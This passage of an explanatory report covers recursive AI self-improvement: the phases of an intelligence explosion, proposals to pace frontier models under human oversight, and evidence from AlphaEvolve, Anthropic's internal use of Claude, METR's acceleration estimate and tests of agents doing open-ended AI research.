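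Companies or governments could also impose a minimum time between model generations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company stop at agreed limits, based partly on pre-training loss, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing its loss data and said that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If a rule required three months of oversight before each new generation, written weights could not bring the cycle below three months.

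### The phases of an explosion

If the generation time has a minimum and ability has a ceiling, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases:

1. **Human-speed growth.** People do the research, and ability grows exponentially.
2. **Acceleration.** AI does more of the research and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. **Machine-speed growth.** The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
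4. **Levelling off.** The remaining improvements run out, and ability approaches its ceiling.

Ability grows exponentially in the third phase only if each generation improves it by the same percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible. If each generation added the same amount, ability would rise in a straight line.

Written weights would prolong the acceleration and make the machine-speed phase faster. The size of the effect depends on the other steps in the cycle. Suppose each generation is 50 percent better than the last, and the ceiling is a million times the starting ability, about 34 generations away:

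| Steps in each cycle | Length of cycle | Growth in a year | Time to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | 147 days | 2.7-fold | 13.7 years |
| Design and testing | 57 days | 13-fold | 5.3 years |
| Design only | 27 days | 240-fold | 2.5 years |

In this example, removing training saves more than eight years, but progress still stops at the same ceiling. The ceiling would rise only if an AI could write designs that training can't produce, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

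Some feedback loops are already far shorter than any of these. Ord's examples range from decades for a new way of making chips, to months for better pre-training, to seconds for rewriting the tools and instructions around an agent. The last loop is the fastest, but an agent that keeps rewriting its own tools while its weights stay the same can improve only a small part of what makes it good at research. Suppose perfect tools would make the agent 20 percent more productive, and each one-minute rewrite closes half of the remaining gap. After ten minutes, the agent would have 99.9 percent of the possible gain, and another million rewrites would add almost nothing. This loop would fail Ord's second condition however short its cycles became, because its gains have a finite sum.

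A model that could rewrite its own weights in minutes would have a loop nearly as fast, and its gains might continue for much longer because each edit could also make the model a better editor. No one yet knows whether they would. In the closest experiment so far, Opus 5.5 repeatedly improved its science network, but Opus 5.5 itself never changed.

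## How far AI systems already improve AI design

AI companies already use each of their models to help build the next. People still choose the goals and gradient descent still sets the weights, but the models now write most of the code and run many of the experiments. Evidence about how much this speeds up progress comes from the companies' own records and from tests in which AI systems do AI research tasks.

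### Faster code for training

In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One program it improved multiplies large tables of numbers during the training of Google's Gemini models. The new code ran 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, which is less than a day of a 90-day run. The old code therefore took up only about 5 percent of the training time, which is the most that any faster replacement could have saved.

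Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a similar task that the company gives every new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains leading models, so AlphaEvolve's 1 percent is probably a better guide to how much one such change speeds up their training.

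Both are level 1 improvements, since they change the training recipe. Lion is another. It is an update rule that Google researchers found in 2023 by having a program mutate and test many candidate rules. Google adopted it for a system that predicts which search adverts people will click on. Lion is a short fixed formula rather than a trained network, so it doesn't count as a level 2 learned optimiser. As far as companies have disclosed, the leading language models still use hand-designed optimisers.

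### AI at work inside Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, researchers still get more than twice as much done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

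Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In May 2026, METR criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and pointed to its own research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. When METR surveyed technical workers, its own staff reported the smallest gains from AI of any group, perhaps because they knew how often people overestimate such gains.

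Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose what to do next in a research project. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and showed various Claude models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. But in 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

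Claude did best when it had a clear score to improve. In one experiment, Anthropic tested how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Scores were expected to fall between what the weak model achieved alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between these scores in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The agents' method, another level 1 improvement, did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

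According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

### METR's estimate of the overall effect

None of these figures shows how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic invited METR to investigate, and METR presented its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

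Over 11 weeks, METR studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training records and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not test the unreleased models itself. Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, and the answer depends on the method. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, give these figures:

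| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |

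METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

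The finding applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark automatically. Progress on less clearly defined tasks may have accelerated less. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot check most of its reasoning. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers speed up. In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.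 The private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

### What a doubling implies

Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Models improve through larger training runs as well as better software. If each normally contributes half of the progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2. If software contributes two-thirds, it has to improve only 2.5 times as fast.

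Cotra then assumes that research needs labour and computing power in equal measure, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. Under that assumption, tripling the research effort with a fixed supply of chips takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, so Cotra guesses that AI now needs to multiply labour by about 10 to maintain the doubled pace. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure at 12. The two figures may be close by coincidence, since the staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

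Cotra's calculation is also evidence about whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion. If σ were 0.5 instead, extra AI researchers could at most double the research effort, so software could not improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast unless AI also made experiments more informative or reduced the compute they need. If METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, then chips have been less of an obstacle so far than the lowest estimates of σ suggest. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

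Anthropic's acceleration may have had a different cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that change. Anthropic's models show a similar change about a year later, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later.

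This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It also means a steady doubled pace is not good evidence of recursive self-improvement, because OpenAI maintained its faster pace without much help from AI agents. A second acceleration would be better evidence. There are signs of one at OpenAI, where models' loss on the company's own code has fallen much faster since early 2026, although larger training runs could explain that.

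Cotra notes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require returns to software research above the threshold for an explosion, and METR did not set out to measure those returns.

### When the research question is open-ended

Most tests of AI systems' research ability give them a number to improve. In PostTrainBench, for example, an agent has a fixed amount of time to train a small language model to answer questions better, and a program scores the result. This is level 1 work, and companies have begun to use AI for it. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 81-page technical document on the models doesn't mention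 this.

Some agents improve themselves without any training. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds up a collection of coding agents that modify their own code, and keeps them based on their scores on programming tests. The agents change the software around a language model but not its weights, so this falls outside the four levels.

Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents would do without a score to guide them. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a prediction model has changed. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running itself, and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed Claude's papers as they would conference submissions, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear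 rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for practical matters, such as fixing a bug in the agent software and extending the deadline. Before the study, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement. They began with ideas much like those of the human authors, then dropped the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small data sets. One agent planned to explore three methods for at least 36 hours but chose one after five hours. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and concluded that no method of that kind could work, a conclusion that one of the human authors called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their money unspent.

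Better feedback might not have helped. A separate copy of the AI reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later criticised. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of trying a new approach. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions.

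Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were judging. Stronger models have also appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find out how much the results change with better models and better agent software.

These failures would slow AI development more if more of it is open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much is. Anthropic argues that major new ideas come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at this work. If Anthropic is right, poor judgement would limit AI's contribution to a new paradigm much more than its contribution to the next few models.

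### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, just before Anthropic's pace picked up. Seven of the 25 had published relevant papers, eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten were recruited through personal contacts, including a training programme in AI safety. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. People who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to accept the invitation, so this result is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

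Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as a need for new concepts. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected ideas to be harder for AI. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

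The two groups also offered explanations for their disagreement. Company researchers said they had watched objections to rapid progress fail one after another. Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Academics said colleagues might think them cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues could not determine which group was better informed.

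One professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work described AI searching through every choice that affects a model except "a parameter of the model itself". In other words, he expected AI to automate level 1 and leave the weights to training.

In a warning published in September 2026, Chan and colleagues also assume that AI will keep training its successors. If tentative extrapolations hold, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete AI research projects that take people months. Chan and colleagues list training runs among the things that could slow an explosion, but say there is no direct evidence of how much they would slow it. They suggest getting around this delay by repeatedly improving a finished model or by training more efficiently, and do not mention written weights. They want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does and what is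 holding it back, because outsiders may otherwise not notice when progress accelerates.

### Has AI replaced any training runs?

None of the reported gains came from replacing a training run:

| Reported gain | What the AI changed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Code used to train Gemini | 1 |
| Anthropic's speed test | Code that trains a small model | 1 |
| Lion | The formula for updating weights | 1 |
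| Weak model supervising a stronger one | The method for training the stronger model | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's work on Luna | The later stages of training | 1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The software around a model | None |

Anthropic's redactions could conceal something more radical, but the timing makes that unlikely to explain the acceleration. The company's models began improving faster after October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, could barely write a working network for a simple video game. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also understood that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

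The record supports the view that AI can speed up its own development while gradient descent still sets the weights. No company has reported trying to make a leading model with AI-written weights, so the record gives no reason to think that doing so is impossible.

AI's present strengths could help with such an attempt, because editing networks takes a lot of code and many small experiments, and a program can often check whether an edited network still works. Choosing which edits to try would be harder. Opus 4.8 gave up on its best ideas after weak tests, and in WeightBench even the leading models could not reliably tell difficult repairs from impossible ones.
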